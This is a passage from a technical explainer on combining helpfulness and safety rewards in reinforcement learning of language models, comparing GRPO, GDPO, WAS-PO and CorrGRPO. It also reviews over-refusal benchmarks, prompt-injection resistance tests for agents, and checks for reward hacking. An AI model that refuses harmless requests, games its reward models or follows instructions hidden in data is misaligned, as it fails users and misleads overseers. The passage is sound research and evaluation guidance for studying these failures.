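
Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on calling software tools, solving maths problems and writing code. The tool-calling models had to follow an output format, and the maths models had to stay within 4,000 tokens. All figures in the table are percentages, and the tool-calling results are averages over five training runs.

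| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Met format or length rule, GRPO | Met format or length rule, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2 | 40.9 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1 | 29.4 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2 | 53.1 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| AIME maths, Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 56.9 | 97.5 | 99.9 |

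GDPO made some of its largest gains on AIME, the hardest of the five maths tests. Across all five tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. GRPO's leads were all below one point, and GDPO kept more responses within the length limit in every comparison. On coding problems with three rewards, the two methods' programs passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO's had fewer bugs and its responses broke the length limit less often.

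A simpler fix would be to combine the rewards first and skip dividing by the standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model this way, none of its test responses followed the output format.

Liu and colleagues found, as Li, Woo and colleagues did in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, that rewarding brevity only in correct answers works better than giving brevity a smaller weight. With this condition, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO.

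Other researchers found less consistent gains from GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four coding models on seven rewards. GDPO's average score across four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, trained a small model on tool calling. On held-out prompts, GDPO scored 0.446 to GRPO's 0.397 with three rewards, but slightly lower than GRPO with two and with four.

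Normalising each reward before combining them helps most clearly when their scales are very different. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without answer keys, using two rewards based on how many of the model's sampled answers agreed and how confident the model was in its own words. When they combined the rewards before normalising, accuracy fell, and the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. Unequal spread distorts the weights in a sum of raw scores in the same way. Normalising first corrects this on every prompt, even as the spreads change during training.

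### How separate normalisation undoes the log-sigmoid transform

The log-sigmoid transform is meant to make differences between very safe responses small, but normalising each reward before the policy update makes them large again. Suppose four responses to a prompt have p_s of 0.990, 0.993, 0.996 and 0.999. Their transformed safety scores differ by at most 0.009. Standardising these scores within the group spreads them to about −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, which is similar to the spread for four responses ranging from dangerous to safe.

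The table adds helpfulness probabilities that fall as safety rises, with equal weights on the two log-sigmoid scores.

| p_h | p_s | Log-sigmoid sum | Advantage, combining first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.990 | −0.12 | 0.82 | −0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.993 | −0.23 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.996 | −0.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.999 | −1.20 | −1.41 | −0.25 |

Combining the scores before normalising them gives the most helpful response the highest advantage, as it should when all four responses are safe, whereas normalising first gives it the lowest. In this group, the standard deviation of the transformed helpfulness scores is 126 times that of the transformed safety scores, so normalising first makes one unit of transformed safety count as much as 126 units of transformed helpfulness. Raising p_s from 99.0% to 99.9% then offsets a fall in p_h from 90% to 29%.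 A reward model can hardly measure such a small difference in safety, so most of this signal is probably noise.

Normalising each score before combining them also weakens the penalty for serious safety failures. Suppose one response has p_h = 0.99 and p_s = 0.001, while three others have p_h = 0.5 and p_s = 0.99. Standardising the safety scores gives −1.5 to the dangerous response and 0.5 to each of the others. Standardising the helpfulness scores gives 1.5 and −0.5. The sums are all zero, so training does not discourage the dangerous response. Combining the scores before normalising gives the dangerous response an advantage of −1.5 and each of the others 0.5.

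The sums would still be zero if the unusual response had p_s = 0.9, because its standardised safety score depends only on its being the one response that differs from the rest. In a group of G responses, no standardised score can be further from zero than (G − 1)/√G, which is 1.5 for four responses and 3.75 for sixteen. A developer can raise the weight on safety, but the penalty still stops growing as failures become more severe. Separate standardisation therefore removes much of the difference in slope that makes the log-sigmoid sum work as an "and".

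The GDPO experiments could not show this problem clearly because most of their rewards were either 0 or 1. Olaleye and colleagues point out that in a group of four, the standard deviation of such a reward is 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the responses score the same. Dividing by it therefore changes little. The problem arises with continuous rewards that can bunch together, such as transformed scores from a reward model.

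Olaleye and colleagues used a continuous reward of this kind, for length, in their own tool-calling runs. Among responses that earned any credit for accuracy, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76. When all four responses in a group passed, GDPO stretched these small differences to a standard spread. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that this may have wasted part of the training signal on noise, but they did not test that explanation against two others.

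Montero and colleagues' soft minimum, described in the previous section, also standardises each reward within the group before combining them, so it carries the same risk for scores that level off.

A developer who wants to keep the "and" should therefore compute the log-sigmoid sum first and normalise only the result. Even then, dividing by the group's standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. A group with sums between −0.02 and −0.01 gets advantages about as large as a group with sums between −5 and 0. As with Llama 2's whitening, dividing by a standard deviation s makes the effective KL weight γ · s, but here s differs between prompts. When all the responses to a prompt are good, s is small and the KL penalty is weaker, which is the opposite of what the transform is meant to achieve. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation avoids this, because every prompt then has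 the same divisor.

If the developer has to normalise first, adding a larger constant to each standard deviation could limit the damage. Olaleye and colleagues used 0.0001, which only prevents division by zero. With a constant of 0.5, the standardised safety scores in the table would lie between −0.009 and 0.009. The GDPO experiments did not test this remedy.

### Removing the correlation between rewards

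Standardising two rewards gives them the same spread but leaves their correlation unchanged. Whitening several rewards together also makes them uncorrelated. The whitening in Llama 2's recipe only rescales a single list of rewards.

Olaleye and colleagues argue that correlated rewards distort the weights a developer chooses. If accuracy and format usually rise together, adding them counts their shared variation twice. Let w be the list of weights, Σ the matrix of correlations between the rewards, and Σ^(1/2) the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. The ordinary weighted sum applies weights of Σ^(1/2) · w to the uncorrelated components closest to the original rewards. For two rewards with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective weights are about 1.10 and 0.74, so the less important reward gains influence.

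Their method, WAS-PO, standardises each reward across the batch and multiplies the results by Σ^(−1/2) before adding them. This applies the chosen weights to the uncorrelated components. However, it can give one of the original rewards a negative weight. Suppose the weights are a and b, with a ≥ b > 0, and the rewards have correlation ρ. After whitening, the weight on the lighter reward is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ)).

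This is negative exactly when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

The threshold is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. Above the threshold, training pushes down the reward with the smaller weight. With equal weights the threshold is 1, so this cannot happen.

Olaleye and colleagues found that whitening reversed the effect of a format reward when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The accuracy reward had a weight of 1, and the format reward, which required the model to state its answer in a set form, had a weight of 0.3. A response could earn the format reward only if it was correct, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. Whitening changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer earned more without the required format than with it.

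Under WAS-PO, the format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards rose to 0.86. As the WAS-PO model stopped following the format, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50. But WAS-PO used a slow-moving average of past correlations, so it kept pushing the format reward down for some time after the correlation had fallen.

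The reversal needs a strong positive correlation, but helpfulness and safety often conflict. When the rewards are negatively correlated, the same formulas imply that whitening protects the reward with the smaller weight. Under Lu and Jiang's condition, a small training step lowers a reward's average if its covariance with the combined reward is negative. In an ordinary weighted sum of two standardised rewards, that covariance is b + aρ for the reward with the smaller weight, where b is its weight, a is the other weight and ρ is the correlation. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and ρ = −0.6, the covariance is −0.1, so the reward's average falls. Whitening raises the covariance to about 0.16, so the average rises instead.

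WAS-PO uses the correlation across the whole batch, though, which can be positive even when the correlation among the responses to each prompt is negative. Suppose half the prompts are harmless and half are dangerous, and responses to the harmless ones score 4 points higher on average on both helpfulness and safety. Within each half, both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5. Over the whole batch, the correlation is (4 − 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. If safety had a weight of 0.3 and helpfulness a weight of 1, whitening would train the model to lower its safety score. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt may reduce the differences between prompts, but a developer would need to measure the correlation in the training batches.

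Two reward models that share training data, as Llama 2's do, may be more positively correlated than their names suggest. Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing or leave them unwhitened. They also advise against whitening a safety reward unless the developer keeps its weight from becoming negative. They base this advice on mathematics and ran no experiments with reward models or safety rewards.

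The tool-calling results give little reason to take the risk. With three rewards, WAS-PO achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, averaging 1.130 to GDPO's 1.089. On held-out prompts, however, its accuracy was 0.438 and GDPO's was 0.446, a difference small enough to be chance. With four rewards, its accuracy was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's in the two pairs of runs with recorded scores. With two rewards, even its training reward was lower than GDPO's. WAS-PO also normalises across the batch instead of within each group, and in the runs with three or four rewards, the researchers did not separate the effect of this change from that of whitening.

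Whether correlation needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that no correction is needed if the weights apply to the original rewards. The log-sigmoid sum is one such case, because its independence assumption doesn't concern correlation across responses. Whitening its two terms would replace a log-probability with a number that has no clear meaning.

### Changing only the size of the update

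Hu and colleagues take correlation into account without changing the exchange rate. Their method, CorrGRPO, adds the rewards first and subtracts the group's average, as GRPO does, but divides by the square root of the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix. With two rewards, this gives

A = (R − mean(R)) / √(2 + 2ρ).

CorrGRPO's divisor is 2 when the rewards are perfectly correlated, 1.41 when they are uncorrelated and 0.45 when their correlation is −0.9. GRPO's standard deviation also depends on correlation, but a reward with a large spread can dominate it. CorrGRPO's divisor does not depend on spread, but the method does not change the sum, so such a reward still dominates the sum unless the developer adjusts the weights.

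CorrGRPO uses the same divisor for every response in a group, so it keeps their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Hu and colleagues show that, apart from the KL penalty, each group's gradient differs from its GRPO gradient only in length. In the four-response table above, the correlation between the transformed scores is −0.94 and the divisor is 0.35. The advantages are 1.15, 0.82, 0.00 and −1.97, so the most helpful of the safe responses still ranks first.

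CorrGRPO should also preserve the flat part of the log-sigmoid transform better than GRPO does, because its divisor doesn't shrink with the spread of the rewards. If all the responses to a prompt are good and their summed rewards differ by only 0.01, the advantages usually stay small. The exception is when the correlation between helpfulness and safety is close to −1, because the divisor then approaches zero. Groups in which the two conflict most sharply therefore get the largest updates for a given difference in reward.

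Hu and colleagues tested the method on coding, tool calling and agent security. The security task most closely resembles balancing helpfulness and safety. Agents had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. One reward was 1 if the agent completed the task, and the other was 1 if the attack failed. An agent that avoids its tools can resist attacks but can't complete the task.

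Across three models and two benchmarks, CorrGRPO had a better combined score for usefulness and security than GRPO in five of six comparisons. On a benchmark not used for training, attacks succeeded less often with CorrGRPO against all three models. On the training benchmark, attacks against the two Qwen2.5 models succeeded slightly more often with CorrGRPO than with GRPO, though still in fewer than 2% of cases, so the better combined scores there came from completing more tasks. The security results include no comparison with GDPO. Both rewards were either 0 or 1, so the experiments provide little evidence about continuous scores with very different spreads.

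Hu and colleagues caution that better results on these benchmarks do not show that a model is safe in real use or against new kinds of attack. Their normalisation can't correct a biased or badly specified reward, and the trained model's behaviour still depends on the chosen rewards and weights.

### What the training libraries do

TRL, a widely used open-source training library, appears to combine rewards before normalising them by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a page of the library's documentation, gives GRPO's usual formula with one reward per response and defines the overall reward as the weighted sum over all reward functions. Developers can change the divisor with the `scale_rewards` setting. Setting it to `"batch"` uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, and `False` skips the division. Both options avoid exaggerating trivial differences within a group, but skipping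 the division makes the size of the updates depend on the scale of the rewards.

Liu and colleagues released implementations of GDPO, which normalises each reward before combining them, for TRL, verl and NeMo RL. The Hugging Face page for *GDPO* describes it as a drop-in replacement for GRPO in verl and TRL that needs only minor code changes. Olaleye and colleagues ran their experiments with a modified copy of TRL 0.18. Because releases differ, a developer should read the code that calculates the advantages in the installed version before relying on either order of normalising and combining.

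TRL also sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero by default, because recent studies found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO. Those studies mostly concern problems with checkable answers, but Wang and colleagues' derivation of the log-sigmoid sum depends on the penalty. Without it, the ideal solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, however small their lead. A developer who wants the behaviour Wang and colleagues derived has to set `beta`, TRL's name for γ, to a positive value.

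The safest way to implement the log-sigmoid sum is to write a single reward function that returns the total. If the developer supplies the helpfulness and safety terms as separate functions, TRL's weighted sum gives the same result, but switching to GDPO later would standardise each term and undo the transform without raising an error. Products, minimums and safety gates must be written as a single function, because a library that only adds rewards can't reproduce them.

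## Choosing a rule and checking the trained model

The combination rules differ most on responses that are good on one property and poor on the other. The table shows their values for four responses to the same prompt, with the centred scores (d_h, d_s) in brackets. For Llama 2's rule, the table uses the centred scores instead of the rule's own uncentred ones and shows the values before whitening. The Inada row uses a threshold of 0, and the penalty row uses Llama 2's threshold of −1.73 with a penalty weight of 10.

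| Rule | Balanced (1.5, 1.5) | Helpful but unsafe (5, −2) | Flat refusal (−2, 5) | Poor on both (−2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 3 | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.40 | −2.13 | −2.13 | −4.25 |
| Product of sigmoids | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Minimum of the two scores | 1.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Helpfulness plus Inada-transformed safety | 2.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Helpfulness minus a penalty below the threshold | 1.5 | 2.3 | −2 | −4.7 |
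| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 1.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 1.5 | −2 | 5 | −2 |

The raw sum gives the first three responses the same score, and any unequal weighting ranks either the unsafe response or the refusal first. The penalty rule also ranks the unsafe response first, but only because its safety score is barely below the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the unsafe response would score −15 and the balanced response would rank first.

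Llama 2's rule scores the balanced response highest on an untagged prompt and the refusal highest on a tagged one. On the untagged prompt, it gives the other three responses equal scores, so training does not favor a safe refusal over a response that is poor on both properties. Taking the minimum of the two scores has the same weakness.

The log-sigmoid sum and the product rank the responses identically, but the gaps between scores differ. At γ = 0.1, training on the log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced response over the unsafe one by a factor of about 33 million, compared with about 245 for the product.

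### What decides the choice

The log-sigmoid sum is the natural first choice if both scores are calibrated log-odds and the developer has a sensible reference for each. It can tolerate some error in scale. If the safety model doubled all its scores, the raw sum would pick the refusal, and if it halved them, the raw sum would pick the unsafe response. The log-sigmoid sum picks the balanced response in both cases, although a scale error can still change the result when the responses' combined scores are closer. A developer with held-out preference pairs should correct the scale before choosing any rule that adds or compares the two scores.

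Bad references do more damage. If both were 5 units too high, the balanced response's lead over the unsafe one under the log-sigmoid sum would shrink from 1.73 to 0.63. A developer with no reference can still use the raw sum, the only rule in the table that uses both scores and is unaffected by the unidentified constant C(x). But creating a reference is usually better, for example from a stock refusal for safety and the base model's median score for helpfulness. A safety classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels doesn't need a reference.

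If the judge returns only "safe" or "unsafe", a gate like SafeSearch's makes more sense, with a fixed penalty for unsafe answers and graded helpfulness for safe ones. If the judge grades responses from 0 to 1 under a written policy, the product is a reasonable choice, because a grade of 0 has a clear meaning and the reward needs no logarithm.

The developer also has to decide how many mild failures are as bad as one severe failure. Suppose two perfectly helpful responses have d_s = −1 and d_s = −10. The log-sigmoid sum scores them 1.3 and 10 below a perfect response, so one severe failure counts as much as about eight mild ones. The product scores them 0.73 and 1.00 below, so the severe failure counts only 1.4 times as much as the mild one. The product is therefore a poor choice for a developer who would accept many mild failures to avoid one severe one. Counting the safety term twice in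 the log-sigmoid sum increases the penalty for every safety failure relative to unhelpfulness, but doesn't change the ratio between severe and mild failures. Raising that ratio requires a steeper penalty for very low safety scores.

### Whether the scores measure what their names say

A combination rule can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing, because the scores are its only inputs. ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, is a useful example because its components are labeled. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, describes ArmoRM's structure. Nineteen "heads" each produce a score, and a gating network uses the prompt to assign them weights that sum to one. Another matrix corrects for bias. For any given prompt, ArmoRM's final score is therefore essentially a weighted sum of the head scores, with constant exchange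 rates between them.

An informal, unreviewed audit from 2026 tested whether the heads predict which of two responses people prefer. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's comparison data, the safety head was right 52% of the time and the helpfulness head 43%, compared with 50% for guessing. On RewardBench, the safety head was right 85% of the time. The low figures are weak evidence against the heads, because the audit pooled pairs judged for helpfulness with pairs judged for harmlessness. Still, the difference between the safety head's two results shows that a head's accuracy depends heavily on the test data.

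The audit's more informative test used 200 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities. The responses in each pair differed clearly in helpfulness but little in the other four qualities. The helpfulness head picked the more helpful response 67% of the time, and the safety head did so 71% of the time. That difference is only eight pairs and could be chance. But a score that measured only safety should pick the more helpful response about half the time, unless the more helpful responses were also safer, which the ratings can't rule out.

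If the safety head partly measures helpfulness, adding the two log-sigmoid scores or multiplying the sigmoids counts helpfulness twice. A safety gate would reject some safe responses for being unhelpful. Changing the rule changes how this error affects training but doesn't remove it.

A harmlessness score can also measure refusal, as it did in the small models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on harmlessness pairs alone. With such a score, the log-sigmoid "and" would favor responses that are both helpful and refusals. A developer should test a safety model both on prompts it should refuse and on prompts it should answer, since a model can do very well on one kind and badly on the other.

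Public benchmarks cover this only partly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench in which a reward model has to pick the right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best reward models in the paper scored almost 97% on the safety subset of 450 prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 88%. However, each safety item has one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that simply favours refusals could score well. The model with the highest overall score got only 66% on following precise instructions, which suggests that the helpfulness score may be the weaker of the two in practice. These results date from mid-2025, so newer reward models may do better.

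*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the benchmark's 450 safety items as having doubtful labels. In one, the response labeled correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds, while a harmless piece of fan fiction is labeled wrong. Six items hardly change the ranking, but training a safety model on similar labels would teach it to reward false refusals.

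A reward model that is accurate on clean test pairs may become less accurate when the input changes slightly. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models under realistic perturbations and found widespread safety weaknesses in nearly all of them. RewardBench 2 exposed far more of these weaknesses than the older RM-Bench. Accuracy on chat also may not carry over to agent tasks. On the safety tasks of *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 39% of cases correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22%. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly a reason to test the current judge on agent tasks.

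If the safety model fails these tests, the developer should retrain it before changing the combination rule. *ARES* (2026) retrained a reward model with adversarial examples that exposed its mistakes. Accuracy on RewardBench's DoNotAnswer subset rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while chat and reasoning scores changed by less than half a point.

### A best-of-k trial before training

Once the scores pass, the developer can compare rules with the least compute by applying them all to the same responses. The developer draws, say, 64 responses from the base model for each of a few hundred prompts, including ordinary, borderline and dangerous ones. Both reward models score every response once. The developer then uses each rule to select the best response to each prompt, and reads the cases where the rules select different responses.

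If the winning responses score high but read badly, the reward models are at fault. If one rule keeps picking unsafe answers or refusals when better responses were available, the problem is that rule, its references or its weights. Sometimes there is no better response to pick. If 2% of the base model's responses are both helpful and safe, about 73% of prompts will have at least one such response among 64 samples, but only 15% will have one among the eight samples in a typical GRPO group. Reinforcement learning would then rarely have a good response to reinforce. The remedy is to fine-tune the model on good examples first, as OpenAI did before safe-completion training.

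The same responses can be used to predict whether training will start to make a property worse. Lu and Jiang showed that this happens when the property's covariance with the combined reward is negative. If a base model gave the four responses in the opening table equally often, the covariance between safety and an equally weighted sum would be 2.3. Raising the helpfulness weight to 0.7 would make it −0.15, so safety would start to fall. With the log-sigmoid sum, the covariance would be 1.8 for both helpfulness and safety.

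The sign can change as the model's responses change, so the developer should repeat the calculation on later checkpoints. Lu and Jiang's training method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. In training runs that did not involve safety, final accuracy on a set of maths problems was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with fixed weights.

A good best-of-k result doesn't guarantee a good result from reinforcement learning. For 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the average RewardBench 2 score and best-of-16 results on mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. None of those tasks tested safety. The researchers also ran PPO with 17 reward models, and those that scored between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark gave similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model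 came from different lineages, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. If a developer's best-of-k trial succeeds but the PPO run fails, they should check where the reward model came from before blaming the rule.

To compare the product with the log-sigmoid sum, which pick the same winners, the developer needs a short training run.

### Both scores together

After training, the developer should plot d_h against d_s for a fresh sample of responses, with separate plots for ordinary, borderline and dangerous prompts. Average scores would not show whether the model alternates between unsafe answers and refusals.

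| Where the responses gather | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, but below the safety reference | Helpfulness is making up for harm | Replace a raw sum with the log-sigmoid sum. If that is already in use, raise the safety reference or count the safety term twice. |
| Safe, but below the helpfulness reference | Refusing is the easiest way to earn reward | Raise the helpfulness reference, train on more harmless prompts, and give credit for safe alternatives. |
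| Just above a safety threshold | The reward ignores safety above the threshold | Raise the threshold or use a graded safety score. |
| Below both references | The references are too demanding, or the base model has no good responses to reinforce | Lower the references or fine-tune on good examples first. |
| Far above both references, with no visible improvement | Reward hacking | Use an earlier checkpoint or a larger γ. |

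These are only likely causes, so the developer should read some responses from each cluster before changing anything. For instance, a safe response to a dangerous request may correctly score below the helpfulness reference if that reference comes from a base model that complies with the request.

The plot also shows the most useful single number, the share of responses that beat both references. This share should rise from the base model's value on each type of prompt. If it stays flat while the combined reward rises, training is either improving responses that already pass or raising one score while lowering the other. The developer can tell these cases apart by counting how many responses pass on helpfulness alone and how many on safety alone. The developer should compare two rules at equal KL divergence.

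The share of sampled responses that are acceptable is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. Even if 1,000 responses include no severe failure, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million requests a day. A developer who cares most about severe harm needs a much larger sample of dangerous prompts and should track the lowest safety scores separately.

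### Refusals of harmless prompts

In benchmarks, false refusals are called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a prompt that can trigger it. Ordinary helpfulness tests seldom reveal the problem because few ordinary prompts sound dangerous, so the developer needs a special set of prompts. XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that resemble unsafe instructions.

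*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models on these and two other benchmarks. The table gives some of its OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

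Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave many unsafe responses, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model is safe. Across all 21 models, the correlation between false refusals and unsafe responses was −0.03, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The comparison is also between models from different developers. Within a single training run, more safety training can still raise false refusals, as it did for Llama 2.

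Refusal rates depend on the benchmark and on the subject. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but 4% on XSTest. On ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall and 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B once refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A developer should break the rate down by subject, because the average can be acceptable even when the model often refuses one group of users.

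Models that take audio also refuse harmless queries. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. A model's refusal rate could differ noticeably across three system prompts, so the developer should run this check with the system prompt that users will get.

The developer should keep the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separate, because a single score can hide excessive refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines them using the F1 score, which treats refusals of harmful requests as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms. A model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and 0.80 if harmful requests outnumber harmless ones by two to one.

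The check is also useful during training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning but give a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, a separate reward scored helpfulness, partly to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. They compared three ways of applying these rewards. Answers to harmful prompts were about equally safe in all three, but with two of them the helpfulness of answers to harmless prompts fell, which tracking safety alone would not have revealed.

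If false refusals rise, the developer should have the safety model score a refusal and a good answer for each affected prompt. If the safety model scores the refusal much higher, it needs retraining on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If it scores the two about equally, the cause is more likely a helpfulness reference that is too low, too much weight on safety, or too few harmless prompts in training. If the rule uses prompt tags, the developer should also check whether the tagger marked those prompts as risky.

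### A judge that training did not use

Checks that rely on the two reward models share their errors, so the developer needs another judge to score the trained model, preferably one from a different model family with different training data. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, like the one Wang and colleagues used, catches fewer mistakes than such a judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward based on an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, which a model can learn to exploit during training. A judge that supplied the training reward is therefore a poor choice for the final test.

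The judge's instructions should penalize both unnecessary refusals and harmful answers. *RM-OPD* (2026) includes a good example. The judge first works out what the request needs, and it treats refusing a harmless request as a failure even if the request sounds dangerous. It then scores what the response delivers, so a stated refusal that still supplies a harmful method scores badly. The judge is also instructed not to reward length or confidence.

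Al Hasan and Biswas had both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B label the responses. The two judges gave very similar rates of over-refusal but substantially different rates of harmful compliance. A person should therefore read a sample of the safety verdicts, especially where two judges disagree.

The outside judge should score responses from the base model, several checkpoints and the final model. If its scores rise with the training reward and then fall while the reward keeps rising, the model has started to exploit the reward models. The developer can return to the last checkpoint before the judge's scores fell, then increase γ or retrain the reward models on the new responses. If the judge already disagreed with the reward models on the base model's responses, over-optimisation did not cause that disagreement. People then have to read the disputed responses and decide whether the fault is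 in the judge's instructions or in the comparisons used to train the reward models.
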